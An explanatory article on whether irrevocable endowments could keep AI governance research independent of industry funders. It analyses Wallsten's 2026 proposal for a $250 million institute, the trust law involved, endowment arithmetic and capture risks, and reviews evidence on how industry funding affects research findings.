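# Irrevocable endowments and the independence of AI governance research from industry

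## What an irrevocable endowment is and what it can and cannot remove

AI governance research studies how companies, governments and international bodies control the development and use of artificial intelligence, and how well their rules work. Much of its funding comes from AI companies or people who made their wealth from them, so scholars often depend on the organisations they are supposed to judge. One proposed remedy is an irrevocable endowment, in which the companies make a single large gift and give up all power over it. Trustees invest the money, and the returns pay for scholars who set their own agenda. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) proposes a $250 million fund of this kind.

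A research body without an irrevocable endowment has to keep asking for money. Facebook (2019) announced $7.5 million over five years for a new institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich, saying that AI poses problems industry alone cannot answer. The company, since renamed Meta, used AI heavily, so its own products fell within the institute's subject.

A research institute with shorter-term funding might depend on the company it studies to renew its budget every December. If one of the institute's researchers finishes a paper in October showing that the company broke its own safety rules, the director has to decide whether to publish before or after the budget meeting, and how strongly to state the finding. The director faces this choice even if the company has threatened no one and doesn't know that the paper exists.

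### Industry capture

Industry capture occurs when what a research body asks, finds or leaves unsaid comes to serve the industry it studies, whether or not anyone intends it. The crude methods are bribery, in which a company pays for a conclusion, and censorship, in which it uses its contract to stop publication. Both tend to leave evidence, such as a payment or a clause, and a university can forbid them.

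Self-restraint leaves much less evidence. The director in the example softens a sentence, or steers a junior colleague to a safer topic, and may sincerely regard this as good judgement. Wallsten argues that such self-restraint makes research bodies with industry money drift towards consensus. He calls the pull "structural, not a failure of leadership", because it affects any institution that depends on the goodwill of the organisations it studies. Wallsten infers this from incentives and a survey of existing institutions, without measuring how strong the pull is.

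A funder can skew research by choosing researchers who already agree with it, without any of them changing their behaviour. Suppose that twenty equally competent economists work on AI licensing, ten who expect it to do good and ten who expect it to do harm. A company that dislikes licensing funds eight of the sceptics and two of the supporters. All ten publish what they believe, and the funded papers are still four to one against licensing. A guarantee of academic freedom would not prevent this, because nobody has interfered with anyone's work.

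However, timid research does not prove capture. Wallsten also finds that governance bodies of every kind, including government institutes with no company money, come to favour questions they can easily measure and report on. A body that never asks whether a company should build a given system may be protecting its funder, or it may just have picked an easier question. An outsider who sees only the publications often cannot tell which.

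### Five forms of money

Reporters and press offices use the word "endow" loosely. Kahn (2019) wrote in *Facebook endows AI ethics institute at German university TUM* that Facebook was "endowing" the Munich institute, but described the money as an initial grant over five years. The difference matters a great deal for independence because grants and endowments leave the funder with different influence over the recipient.

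With an annual grant, the funder decides each year whether to keep paying. With a longer grant, the funder makes that decision less often. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, started with £5 million over five years from the Nuffield Foundation, a charity. A five-year term gives researchers several years in which no renewal decision is near, but they still face one when the grant ends.

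A pledge is a promise of future money. An institute may have received only a small part of a large announced total, and the funder can withhold the rest until the last instalment is paid. Payment can also depend on conditions. According to Wallsten, a 2018 grant of up to £13.3 million to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute depended partly on whom the institute managed to hire.

A spend-down fund is money that the institute already holds and uses up over a set period. During that period, the funder cannot punish an unwelcome finding by stopping payment. As the end approaches, the institute has to look for new money and becomes more like an institute that depends on grants.

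An endowment is a fund that trustees invest so that the returns can pay for an institution, ideally indefinitely. If the fund is large enough, the institution never has to ask the donor for more money.

A compulsory levy differs from all of these because the law requires every firm in an industry to contribute, according to some formula. A public or intermediary body then distributes the money. No single firm can withdraw its share, but the legislature can withdraw the funding, and firms can lobby the legislature. The US AI Safety Institute gives some idea of the risk, although it was funded by ordinary government appropriations and not by a levy. A new administration renamed it and changed its mission within two years of its creation.

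### What "irrevocable" means in law

The usual legal form for such a gift is a trust. *Independence With a Purpose*, by Thomas, Duda and Maurer, describes how a trust ordinarily works. A settlor puts property into the trust, a trustee manages it according to the trust's terms, and beneficiaries can sue if the trustee mismanages it. A charitable trust has no beneficiaries in the usual sense, because it supports a purpose such as education or science and serves the community at large.

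The settlor is the person or company that creates the trust and puts the first property into it. The Vermont Trust Code's *General Provisions and Definitions*, which follows a model law that many American states have adopted, extends the term to anyone who contributes property. If three AI companies paid into one fund, each would ordinarily be the settlor of its own portion. A reader would therefore have to check what powers each company kept.

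Under the same code, a trust is revocable if the settlor can revoke it without the consent of the trustee or a person with an opposing interest. A trust is irrevocable if the settlor cannot revoke it in this way. Under the Utah Code's *Revocation or amendment of revocable trust* (2025), the settlor may revoke or amend a trust unless its terms expressly make it irrevocable.

In a 1946 case in Delaware's Court of Chancery, Vice-Chancellor Pearson wrote that declaring a trust irrevocable does not stop a sole settlor who is also the sole beneficiary from ending it. A research endowment should be safe from that problem because it benefits the public, but the case shows that this protection depends on someone other than the giver having a stake in the money.

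Irrevocability also has limits that matter more for research. It does not oblige the giver to add money later, so a fund that starts too small stays too small unless someone gives more. It also does not fix the trust's purpose permanently. According to the commentary in the Vermont Trust Code, courts may modify or end charitable trusts under the cy pres doctrine, which lets a judge redirect a gift to a similar purpose when, for instance, the original one has become impossible to carry out.

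The largest gap is the reserved power, a right that the giver keeps in the founding documents. The Delaware Code's *Qualified Dispositions in Trust* shows how much a giver can keep. A trust under this statute must be irrevocable, yet it still counts as irrevocable if the giver can

- veto payments out of the trust,
- remove trustees and appoint new ones, or
- take back the trust's assets by substituting other property of equal value.

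The statute governs trusts that shield a person's property from creditors and does not set rules for charities. It also voids any side agreement that gives the transferor more than the listed rights. Still, a company with a veto over payments could stop a researcher's salary without taking back any money, and its gift would remain legally irrevocable. Companies do reserve powers in practice. Thomas and colleagues report that in the irrevocable trust behind Meta's Oversight Board, the company could appoint further trustees and kept the right to consent to changes to the investments.

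### Six means of influence

A funder can affect research in six ways, and an endowment by itself removes only one of them, the renewal of money.

| Means of influence | How it works | Does an endowment remove it by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal of money | The funder decides whether to pay again | Yes, if the fund covers the costs |
| Appointments | The funder picks trustees or the director, or picks the people who do | No. The founding documents have to exclude it |
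| Mandate | The funder writes the purpose that the body must serve | No. The endowment makes the first mandate last longer |
| Choice of researchers and questions | The funder, or someone it trusts, decides who gets money and for what | No. This depends on who controls hiring and grants |
| Access to data | The company decides who may see its models, records and staff | No |
| Value of the asset given | The fund holds the company's shares and falls when they fall | No. A gift of shares creates this tie |

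The need to renew funding probably belongs at the top of the list, because it is what leads directors to restrain themselves. But an endowment removes that need only as long as the institute doesn't want more money. An institute that wants to double in size, or that has lost a third of its fund in a bad market, will start thinking about a second gift, and its old funder is the obvious one to ask.

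Without renewal, a funder can no longer stop paying for bad work, just as it can no longer stop paying for honest work. The institute therefore needs some other safeguard against becoming lazy or eccentric, which the gift itself does not provide.

A funder shapes appointments and mandate mostly at the founding. Wallsten draws on a 1987 article by McCubbins, Noll and Weingast about how politicians control government agencies for the point that influence is strongest at creation, when founders build their preferences into structures that outlast their involvement. This is a concern for research endowments because a company could choose a friendly first board, give it a narrow mandate and then have no further involvement. If the board fills its own vacancies, the friendly majority may reproduce itself for decades, even if the company never interferes after the founding.

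Selection works through the choice of researchers and questions. Under a scholar-led agenda, researchers choose their own questions, rather than the funder or a programme director. Someone still has to choose the researchers, and whoever makes the first few appointments has a large influence on which questions the institute's researchers later pursue.

After the gift, a company can still influence researchers week after week by controlling their access. Researchers who want to test an unreleased model, or to compare a company's safety rules with its internal records, need the company's permission, and they need it again for the next paper. Wallsten argues that depending on a company for access pulls a research body towards consensus much as depending on it for money does, and proposes that scholars avoid this by studying actors, incentives and institutions, for which public information is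 enough. That may well work for some questions, but not for those that can be answered only with inside information, such as whether a company skipped a safety test that it had promised to run.

### The arithmetic

Whether an endowment ends the need for renewal depends on its size, its return and how much the institute spends. If the institute draws 5% of a $250 million fund each year, it can spend $12.5 million, close to the roughly $12 million a year that Wallsten proposes.

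The return that counts is the real return, meaning the return after inflation. If investments gain 7% in a year while prices rise 3%, the fund can buy only about 3.9% more than before. Suppose the institute raises its spending in line with prices, so that it always spends the equivalent of $12.5 million in today's money. Each year the fund grows by the real return and then pays out that amount. If the payment is larger than the growth, the fund shrinks, next year's growth is smaller, and the decline speeds up. The number of years until the money runs out is

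n = ln[S ÷ (S − r × F)] ÷ ln(1 + r)

where

- n is the number of years the fund lasts,
- F is the size of the fund at the start ($250 million),
- S is yearly spending in today's money ($12.5 million), paid at the end of each year,
- r is the yearly real return, written as a decimal (0.04 for 4%), and
- ln is the natural logarithm.

At a real return of 4%, the fund earns $10 million in its first year and pays out $12.5 million. The first bracket becomes 12.5 ÷ (12.5 − 10), or 5. The natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.609 and that of 1.04 is about 0.0392, so the fund lasts about 41 years. The formula applies only while S is larger than r × F, because otherwise returns cover spending and the fund never runs out.

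| Real return | How long $250 million lasts at $12.5 million a year | Fund needed to pay $12.5 million a year for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 26 years | $625 million |
| 3% | about 31 years | about $417 million |
| 4% | about 41 years | $312.5 million |
| 5% | permanently | $250 million |

A 5% draw is permanent only if the trustees keep earning at least 5% above inflation. If they earn less, the endowment is really a spend-down fund that will eventually run out. Even so, thirty or forty years without having to seek renewal is far longer than a five-year grant provides, and it may be longer than the research questions stay relevant. A fund designed to be spent down over ten years also costs much less. At a 4% real return, about $101 million would pay $12.5 million a year for that period.

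The formula somewhat overstates how long the fund would last. It assumes the same return every year, but market returns vary. If the fund lost a fifth of its value just after the gift and then earned a steady 5%, it would last about 33 years instead of for ever. If the institute took its money at the start of each year, the 41 years would fall to about 37. Salaries may also rise faster than general prices, which would make a 4% return behave more like 3%.

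Trustees can avoid running out of money by spending 5% of the fund's current value each year, so that the institute shrinks instead of closing. At a 4% real return, its yearly budget would fall from $12.5 million to about $8.4 million after forty years, and at 3% to about $5.6 million.

All of this assumes a broad mix of investments. If the gift consists of one company's shares and they fall by 60%, the $250 million becomes $100 million and a 5% draw yields $5 million. An institute that kept spending $12.5 million a year would run out of money in about ten years at a 4% return. The shares would have to rise by 150% to restore the original fund. Until the trustees sell them, the scholars' salaries depend on the share price of a company they study, and a finding that leads to stricter regulation could cut their budget. The trustees can end this dependence by selling the shares early and buying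 other investments, provided that the founding documents let them sell without the company's permission.

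## The 2026 proposal for an endowed AI governance institute

Scott Wallsten is an economist and the president of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that technology and telecoms companies have helped fund. His March 2026 paper begins by arguing that people who work on AI governance lack shared concepts. He counts at least four meanings of "AI safety", from making systems pursue their intended goals to designing the institutions that oversee developers, and thinks that officials and researchers misunderstand each other as a result. He wants a new institute to spend a decade or more developing better concepts and finding out which policies work.

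Wallsten's model is the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that became an independent nonprofit in 1948. Over roughly fifteen years, RAND and affiliated researchers worked out much of the vocabulary of nuclear strategy, including "second-strike capability", a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Wallsten acknowledges RAND's failures, citing Alex Abella's 2008 history for the charge that its analysts expected people to behave rationally and miscalculated badly over Vietnam. He also grants that nobody can know whether the same concepts would have emerged without RAND. RAND is a precedent for putting good researchers to work on a new problem for a long time, but not for an endowment, because much of its money came from the government it advised.

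### Staff, budget and site

The institute would have ten senior scholars and four postdoctoral researchers, plus 20 to 30 visitors a year, each staying three to six months. The scholars would choose their own projects within a set of shared questions, with no programme directors above them. Wallsten puts the full yearly cost at $11.62 million, which he rounds to $12 million.

| Item | Yearly cost | Largest parts |
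|---|---|---|
| Research | $4.80 million | Scholars $3.0 million, visitors $1.5 million |
| Editing and events | $1.57 million | Workshops and conferences $0.8 million |
| Leadership and administration | $2.45 million | Includes $0.3 million for audits, outside reviews and the board |
| Premises, travel, benefits and reserve | $2.80 million | Campus $0.8 million, reserve $0.8 million |

The campus would be outside any major metropolitan area. Wallsten expects that scholars in Washington or Brussels would spend their time networking with the officials whose decisions they study.

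The institute would not need access to AI companies' models or training data. Wallsten points out that Thomas Schelling and Albert Wohlstetter, two leading nuclear strategists, needed no enriched uranium to develop deterrence theory. The comparison suits some of the planned work, such as modelling how AI companies compete, but it is weaker for two planned publications, a yearly assessment of whether companies' safety frameworks change their behaviour and reports that establish the facts after something goes wrong. The scholars would often need the companies' internal records for both.

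### The argument in four steps

Wallsten makes the case for company money near the end of the paper. It can be set out as follows:

1. Companies that keep paying for a research body have leverage over it.
2. An irrevocable endowment ends that leverage.
3. All the frontier AI companies would gain from a credible independent body, and none of them could create one alone.
4. The companies should therefore endow one, and they could not capture it afterwards.

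### Does continuing money give leverage?

A dispute at New America, another Washington think tank, shows why people worry about continuing funding and why donors' leverage is hard to prove. New America dismissed Barry Lynn, who ran its Open Markets programme and had criticised Google as a monopoly. Hackett (2017) reported in *Google-Funded Think Tank Disputes Why It Booted Antitrust Crusader* that New America had received millions of dollars from Google and from Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company, and that Lynn's views had reportedly displeased big donors. New America disputed that this was why it dismissed him. Lynn went on to head a new body, the Open Markets Institute, as Morris (2017) described in *‘Censored’ by Google, Barry Lynn Doubles Down on Anti-Monopoly Crusade*.

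Outsiders cannot tell whether New America would have kept Lynn if Google had given it nothing. Its managers could have dismissed him even with an endowment, because an endowment secures an institution's income, not each scholar's job.

A funder's leverage also depends on its share of the budget. If three companies each paid a third of $12 million a year, losing one would cost the institute $4 million, more than the salaries of all fourteen scholars. Public Knowledge, a technology policy advocacy group, accepts no more than 10% of its annual budget from any single corporation. Under the same rule, Wallsten's institute would lose at most about $1.2 million if one company left.

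A cap helps much less when funders share an interest. *Our Supporters*, the donor page of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, lists Alphabet, Amazon and Anthropic among those that gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. A think tank with such donors might offend all three by publishing a paper that calls for strict AI licensing.

The Technology Policy Institute itself depends on continuing contributions. Civic Intelligence's *Technology Policy Institute*, which reproduces the institute's tax filings, shows that contributions made up $1.28 million of its $1.33 million revenue in 2013. The filing lists 19 contributors, including Amazon, AT&T, Comcast, Facebook, Google, Intel and Verizon. Comcast gave $200,000, about 15% of that year's revenue. According to the filing, the institute's policy was to keep a year's programme expenses in reserve in case contributions stopped.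 Revenue had grown to about $2 million by 2024. The donor list dates from 2013, so current donors may be different.

Hananoki, in *Telecoms Gave These Organizations Millions*, an article for the advocacy group Media Matters, reported that the cable industry's trade association gave the institute $1 million from 2011 to 2014, nearly a fifth of the institute's revenue over those years. Hananoki objected that the institute's president emeritus did not mention this money in an opinion piece praising a plan to roll back net neutrality rules that the cable industry opposed.

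The think tank behind the proposal has taken money from Amazon, Google and Facebook (now Meta), which all develop AI and which the institute would study. This does not show that the companies influenced the paper, which includes a statement that the views are Wallsten's alone, but it is a good reason to check the paper's assurances about company influence carefully.

### What the board rules would block

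The companies' leverage ends only if they also give up any power to interfere. Wallsten lists five rules for the board in a footnote. The rules would prevent much of the open interference a donor could attempt, but each leaves some decisions to the people who write the founding documents.

| Rule | What it would stop | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| No donor seats | A company's representative voting as a trustee | Trustees who used to work for the company or share its outlook |
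| No donor veto | A company blocking a decision | Private complaints to the director |
| No donor clawbacks | A company taking its money back after a bad report | Refusal to give more |
| Staggered trustee appointments | Someone replacing the whole board at once | A like-minded board that picks its own successors |
| Public conflict rules | Hidden financial ties | Ties that everyone knows about |

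Staggered appointments protect the institute's first board, whether it is independent of the donor companies or friendly to them. Suppose the companies choose all nine founding trustees and three seats come up each year. After the first round, six of the original trustees remain, enough to outvote the newcomers. If the board fills its own vacancies, the original trustees will also have chosen those newcomers.

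The five rules also do not cover the form of the gift, so the companies could still give shares, which would tie the institute's income to the companies' success.

### Would the companies gain, and would they pay?

Wallsten argues that competition pushes each company to weaken its safety commitments. His example is Anthropic, which in February 2026, citing competitive pressure, dropped a categorical promise not to train models above certain capability thresholds without proven safeguards. Yet all the companies suffer if a preventable failure leads legislators to overreact or the public to lose confidence in AI. Reliable evidence about which rules work would help all of them, but few people would trust it if it came from a single company.

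A one-off, irrevocable gift suits this problem quite well because a company under pressure cannot take it back, whereas it can abandon a promise about its future conduct.

The difficulty is getting companies to make the gift. Wallsten calls the institute a public good, so a company would benefit whether or not it had paid. If three companies split $250 million equally, each would pay about $83 million, and each would do best if the other two paid for everything. Wallsten replies that the sum is tiny compared with the companies' combined value, which he put at hundreds of billions of dollars. This shows that they can afford the gift, but it doesn't show that any of them would choose to contribute.

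The companies would not all gain equally. Wallsten cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, in which the best overall grade among seven leading companies was a C+ and no company scored above a D for existential safety planning. A company that ranks near the bottom has little reason to fund a more thorough and credible ranking.

A company can also benefit from an institute that only looks independent. The company would probably benefit more from a respected institute that publishes mild findings than from one that publishes harsh ones. The interest that might lead companies to fund the institute therefore also gives them a motive to shape it while they still can.

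### Could the companies capture it?

Wallsten writes that the endowment model ensures the companies "cannot capture it once created", but his own account of how institutions begin suggests that the risk of capture is greater before the institute is created.

That account rests on McCubbins, Noll and Weingast's argument that politicians have the most influence over an agency when they create it. Wallsten applies this argument to his proposed institute, saying that its founders' choices about the board, the appointment rules and the research mandate would matter more than any later declaration of independence. He says that the structure must also restrain the founders themselves.

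The argument may apply even more strongly to a company than to a legislature. Legislators who dislike an agency's actions can hold hearings or cut its budget. A company that has made an irrevocable gift and kept no powers can do neither, so it has to get what it wants when the institute is founded.

Wallsten's plan gives the companies a large part in founding the institute. Two or three frontier AI companies and one or two major foundations would provide the first money, which would pay for setting up a board, hiring a director and appointing the first four or five scholars. He expects the first five hires to define the institute's intellectual identity for at least a decade. He does not say who would select the first trustees.

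The director would then commission studies on two or three of the institute's questions. One possible question is whether outsiders could verify what AI developers are doing by tracking chips and energy use. Another is when competition between developers makes AI safer. Both deserve study, but AI companies would probably find the second more comfortable. Wallsten would choose questions partly by how tractable they are, although he also warns about research bodies that drift towards easy ones.

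The timing of the endowment is a bigger problem. Wallsten wants to raise it during the institute's first two years, using the early research to persuade donors. He is firm that good work should come before the large gift, and donors may well insist on that order. But the scholars would then be publishing their first findings about the companies while asking those same companies for most of the institute's future income. If three companies contributed equally, one that disliked a report could withhold about $83 million during the endowment campaign, some twenty times the roughly $4 million it could withhold under annual funding.

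The founders could reduce this pressure by having foundations alone pay for the first two years, which would cost $9–14 million on Wallsten's estimates, or by having the companies sign binding pledges before the research began. Early pledges, though, would commit the companies to giving $250 million to an institute that had not yet produced anything.

The claim also depends on how much of the $250 million ever arrives. In the appendix, Wallsten budgets for no endowment income at all. This may only be cautious planning, since he adds that any such income would reduce the need for fundraising. But he also calls a mixture of income the most resilient model. It would combine

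- general support from foundations and individuals,
- government grants for particular projects,
- membership fees from companies and public bodies that want access to the research and events, and
- income from a partial endowment, for which his example is $50 million.

The table applies his 5% draw to endowments of different sizes and assumes the full $11.62 million budget.

| Endowment | Yearly income | Left to raise each year | Share of budget left to raise |
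|---|---|---|---|
| $250 million | $12.5 million | Nothing | 0% |
| $100 million | $5 million | $6.62 million | 57% |
| $50 million | $2.5 million | $9.12 million | 78% |
| None | Nothing | $11.62 million | 100% |

With a $50 million endowment, the institute would have to raise more than three-quarters of its budget every year. If companies supplied some of that money through membership fees, they could threaten to leave, which is the leverage the endowment was supposed to end. The claim of independence would then hold only for the endowed money, which the companies could not take back or redirect.

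With mixed funding, the institute could survive the loss of any one supporter. Wallsten himself warns that a single source of money creates a "single point of institutional failure". But mixed funding only spreads the risk, whereas the full endowment exposes the institute to a few companies only at the beginning. The smaller endowment may be more likely. The Santa Fe Institute, whose structure Wallsten takes as a precedent, was meant to have a $300 million endowment, but forty years later it was running recurring deficits.

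### Objections to a new institute

Some objections in the paper are to regulating AI rather than to the institute itself. For example, strict rules may protect large companies from new competitors, and controlling computing power may require controlling the whole digital economy. Wallsten accepts that these are serious risks and wants the institute to study them. The institute could find that some AI risks are better left unregulated, so its value does not depend on regulation being a good idea.

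A more direct objection is that governments should build on institutions that already exist. In 2023, for instance, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation modelled on the bodies that oversee aviation and shipping. Wallsten replies that nobody yet understands competition in AI well enough to know which institutions to copy, but admits that this is contestable. He also argues that research groups such as Georgetown University's CSET and the UK-based GovAI cover parts of the subject on short-term grants. That is a good argument for longer-term funding, but a donor could provide that funding by endowing one of those groups.

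The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre, sponsored by the Commerce Department, to work on AI science, standards, security risks and export controls. The centre would not need a gift from the companies, but it would depend on politicians for its budget and mandate, which is why Wallsten regards new government bodies as fragile.

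Klein and Patrick argued in 2024 that several coordinating organisations, rather than one, should handle different parts of AI governance. Wallsten answers that these organisations could not coordinate without shared concepts, which his institute would supply. He concedes that the research itself might also benefit from several institutes, but thinks there are too few good researchers to divide among them yet.

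The danger of capture strengthens the case for several institutes rather than one. If one institute's founders gave it a friendly board and a narrow mandate, scholars at another, with different founders, could expose the gaps in its work. But each institute would be smaller. Five endowments of $50 million would each yield $2.5 million a year, enough to cover only the ten senior scholars' salaries.

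The most basic objection is that AI governance may not be a well-defined problem. Nuclear strategists had a clear disaster to prevent, whereas the risks of AI are varied and tied to its benefits. On this view, standards, competition and piecemeal laws may produce a tolerable order, as they largely did for the internet. Wallsten replies that democracies have spent two decades trying to correct the internet's failures. He adds that an unnecessary institute would waste about $12 million a year, but the loss could be far greater if the world needs the institute's concepts and lacks them.

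This comparison works better for annual funding than for an irrevocable endowment. Annual funders who decide the institute is useless can stop after five years, having spent $35–47 million by Wallsten's estimates, whereas companies that have endowed it have already committed $250 million. Wallsten says the institute should be easy to wind down, and that its design should be revised or abandoned if its research has not informed any decision within five years. He wants outside reviewers with no stake in its survival to judge its usefulness. But once the donors have given up their powers, the trustees would ordinarily decide whether to close it, and they would have a secure income and little outside pressure to act on a bad review.

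The proposal had no announced backer when Wallsten restated it on March 25, 2026, in a Technology Policy Institute opinion piece, *The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development*. He described building these research tools as "an investment nobody is making". As of October 2026, the Technology Policy Institute had announced neither a donor nor a launch on its web page for the Wallsten paper.

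## What is measured about industry funding and research findings

Wallsten's case for an endowment assumes that research suffers when it depends on company money. Medical researchers have tested that assumption for decades by comparing the conclusions of company-funded studies with those of other studies. They often find a funding effect, meaning that company-funded studies tend to favour the funder. Studies of AI and social media research have mostly counted scholars' ties to companies or compared the topics scholars choose. Those counts indicate how many scholars a company might be able to influence, but not whether it has changed anyone's findings.

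### Drug trials

In 2017, Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical research, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* by Andreas Lundh and colleagues. The review covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded by other sources.

Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 67 out of 100 sponsored ones would. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in favourable conclusions is 19% to 51%, so it is fairly certain that there is an increase, but its size is uncertain. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. Only four papers compared findings about harmful side effects, too few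 to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

Industry-sponsored trials did no worse than other trials on the usual checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments or followed them up. They did slightly better on blinding, which keeps people in a trial from knowing who receives which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often, so a referee who checked only the methods would miss much of the problem.

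The gap in quality is much wider among meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* (Jørgensen, Maric and colleagues, 2008) scored the quality of 39 meta-analyses of drugs on a scale from 0 to 7. The ten with industry support had a median score of 2.5, against 6 for the eighteen with non-profit support or none. The sample is small, but AI governance research probably resembles meta-analyses more than drug trials, because it also involves deciding which evidence to include and how much weight to give it.

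Industry-funded studies sometimes report smaller effects than other studies. A meta-analysis of animal experiments on statins, *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, found an average effect of 1.99 in studies without industry money and 0.73 in studies funded only by industry. The industry-only group contained only three studies, but twelve with mixed funding gave a similar figure of 0.67. One plausible reason is that a funder's interest in favourable results depends on how it plans to use the research, and a company deciding whether to pay for expensive human trials wants to know if the drug works.

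### Reviews of passive smoking

The largest funding effect among the studies discussed here is in tobacco research. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) covers 106 review articles from 1980 to 1995. Two assessors judged the articles' quality without knowing who had written them. Of the 39 reviews that called passive smoking harmless, 29 had authors who had taken money from the tobacco industry or joined activities it sponsored.

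Barnes and Bero then controlled for each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status. Affiliation was the only factor that still predicted the harmless verdict, with an odds ratio of 88.4. If 10% of unaffiliated authors called passive smoking harmless, for example, that ratio would mean that about 91% of affiliated authors did. The confidence interval is very wide, from 16.4 to 476.5, but even its lower end would mean about 65%.

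Tobacco is probably an extreme case. The companies had one claim to defend, their sales depended on it, and they paid for research through their own council. AI companies want many different things from policy, and some ask for regulation. A funding effect in AI governance might therefore be smaller. It might also be harder to detect, because researchers would first have to agree on which conclusions favour which company.

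### University energy centres

University policy centres are a closer comparison for an AI governance institute. Almond, Du and Papp (2022), in *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, studied 26 centres in the United States, Britain and Canada. They ran 1,168,194 sentences that mentioned particular energy sources through VADER, a program that scores text using a list of positive and negative words.

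Centres that relied heavily on fossil fuel companies wrote more positively about natural gas than about renewables, and were as positive about gas as the American Gas Association, the industry's lobby. Centres that relied less on these companies were more positive about solar and hydro power. Only 23% of the reports that centres at MIT, Columbia and Stanford published from 2009 to 2020 acknowledged their funding, so readers could seldom check who had paid.

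Jason Bordoff has an obvious stake in the dispute because he heads the Columbia centre, which the study classed among the fossil-funded ones. He and the economist Geoffrey Heal nevertheless raised serious problems with the study. *Comments on Almond et al* (Bordoff and Heal, 2025) points out that VADER scores the tone of a whole sentence, not its attitude to gas. It gave a very positive score to "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas." Bordoff and Heal also found that about a third of the 1,556 passages from their centre were scraps of tables, headings and footnotes rather than proper sentences.

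When Bordoff and Heal asked ChatGPT specifically about gas in the same passages, it classed 24% as positive and 65% as neutral, whereas VADER had classed 68% as positive. This gives strong reason to distrust the absolute scores, but the recheck covered only one centre. A tool that scores every centre too positively could still rank them correctly. Testing whether the difference between them holds would require rescoring the reports of all 26 centres.

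The choice of comparison is harder to fix. The Columbia centre writes about gas pipelines, wars and energy markets, whereas many of the centres with less fossil fuel money concentrate on climate change, so their language could differ without any influence from donors. The results for oil were also the reverse of those for gas. Centres with less fossil fuel money wrote more favourably about oil, although most of the donor companies earn more from oil than from gas. In *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al*, a longer version of their critique, Bordoff and Heal (2025) add that the original paper acknowledges having no causal evidence. The study is best treated as a reason for further research, and its evidence is much weaker than the evidence on drugs or tobacco.

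### Comments to regulators

Before American federal agencies adopt a new rule, they invite comments from companies, charities and the public. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) used records of this process from 2003 to 2016 to examine whether nonprofits' comments were related to the donations they received. Regulators may not know about a grant, so they can mistake a donor and its grantee for two independent commenters.

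According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, a nonprofit that had recently received at least $5,000 from a company's foundation was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as the company. This increase is relative, so a 1% chance of commenting would rise to just under 2%. The estimate accounts for companies' tendency to support nonprofits with similar interests. The nonprofits' comments also resembled their donors' in wording, and Bertrand and colleagues reported in the 2018 working paper that this was not because the nonprofits used the same words to disagree with their donors.

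The working paper also found that an agency's discussion of its final rule was more similar to a company's comments when the company's recent grantees had commented too. Most of these nonprofits are not research institutes, and their comments are not research findings. But AI governance institutes also write to regulators, and that may be the most valuable thing they do for a company.

Most corporate giving probably has non-political motives. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, estimated that 6.3% of large American companies' charitable giving may be political. That was still 2.5 times what companies gave each year through political action committees, which make their campaign donations.

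### Ties in social media and AI research

The most detailed recent evidence on the technology industry concerns social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It looked for authors who had worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, received money from them or written papers with their staff. It counted only ties recent enough for the journals' disclosure rules, which go back three to five years.

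The study found industry ties in 49% of the papers, but readers could have identified a link to industry from only 20% of them. Among the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. About a third of the papers with an academic editor were handled by one who also had industry ties, and none of the papers disclosed this.

The true figures may be higher. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared editors' CVs with public records, the records showed only 14% of the years in which companies had funded those editors. But the definition also includes some weak ties. For example, a paper about X counts if one of its authors recently wrote something with a Microsoft researcher. Even careful critics of the industry have small connections to it. Google and Meta paid for conference accommodation for two of the study's four authors, as the paper discloses.

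Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared the topics of papers, not their conclusions. Papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms themselves work. A company would probably prefer research on sharing, since it directs attention to users' behaviour and away from the product. Research on mental health, where companies also have a lot to lose, showed no such imbalance.

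The gap between companies and universities is smaller in their choice of AI research topics. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers published by five AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes problems after release, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical use, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. Company money probably doesn't fully explain why so few papers covered these problems, because university researchers also lack the usage records they would need to study them.

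Counts of company ties in AI research vary widely, largely because researchers define a tie differently. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) searched the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences for company funding. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) checked authors' employers for 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), a much-cited study, looked at the whole careers of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley.

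| Study | What counts as a tie | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Gnewuch and Ruas | The paper thanks a company for funding | 10% of AI conference papers, 2018–2022 |
| Bosten and Kleinberg | At least one author gives a company affiliation | 28% of language-processing papers, 2000–2024 |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | An author had company funding, employment or co-authors in the past three to five years | 49% of prominent social media papers |
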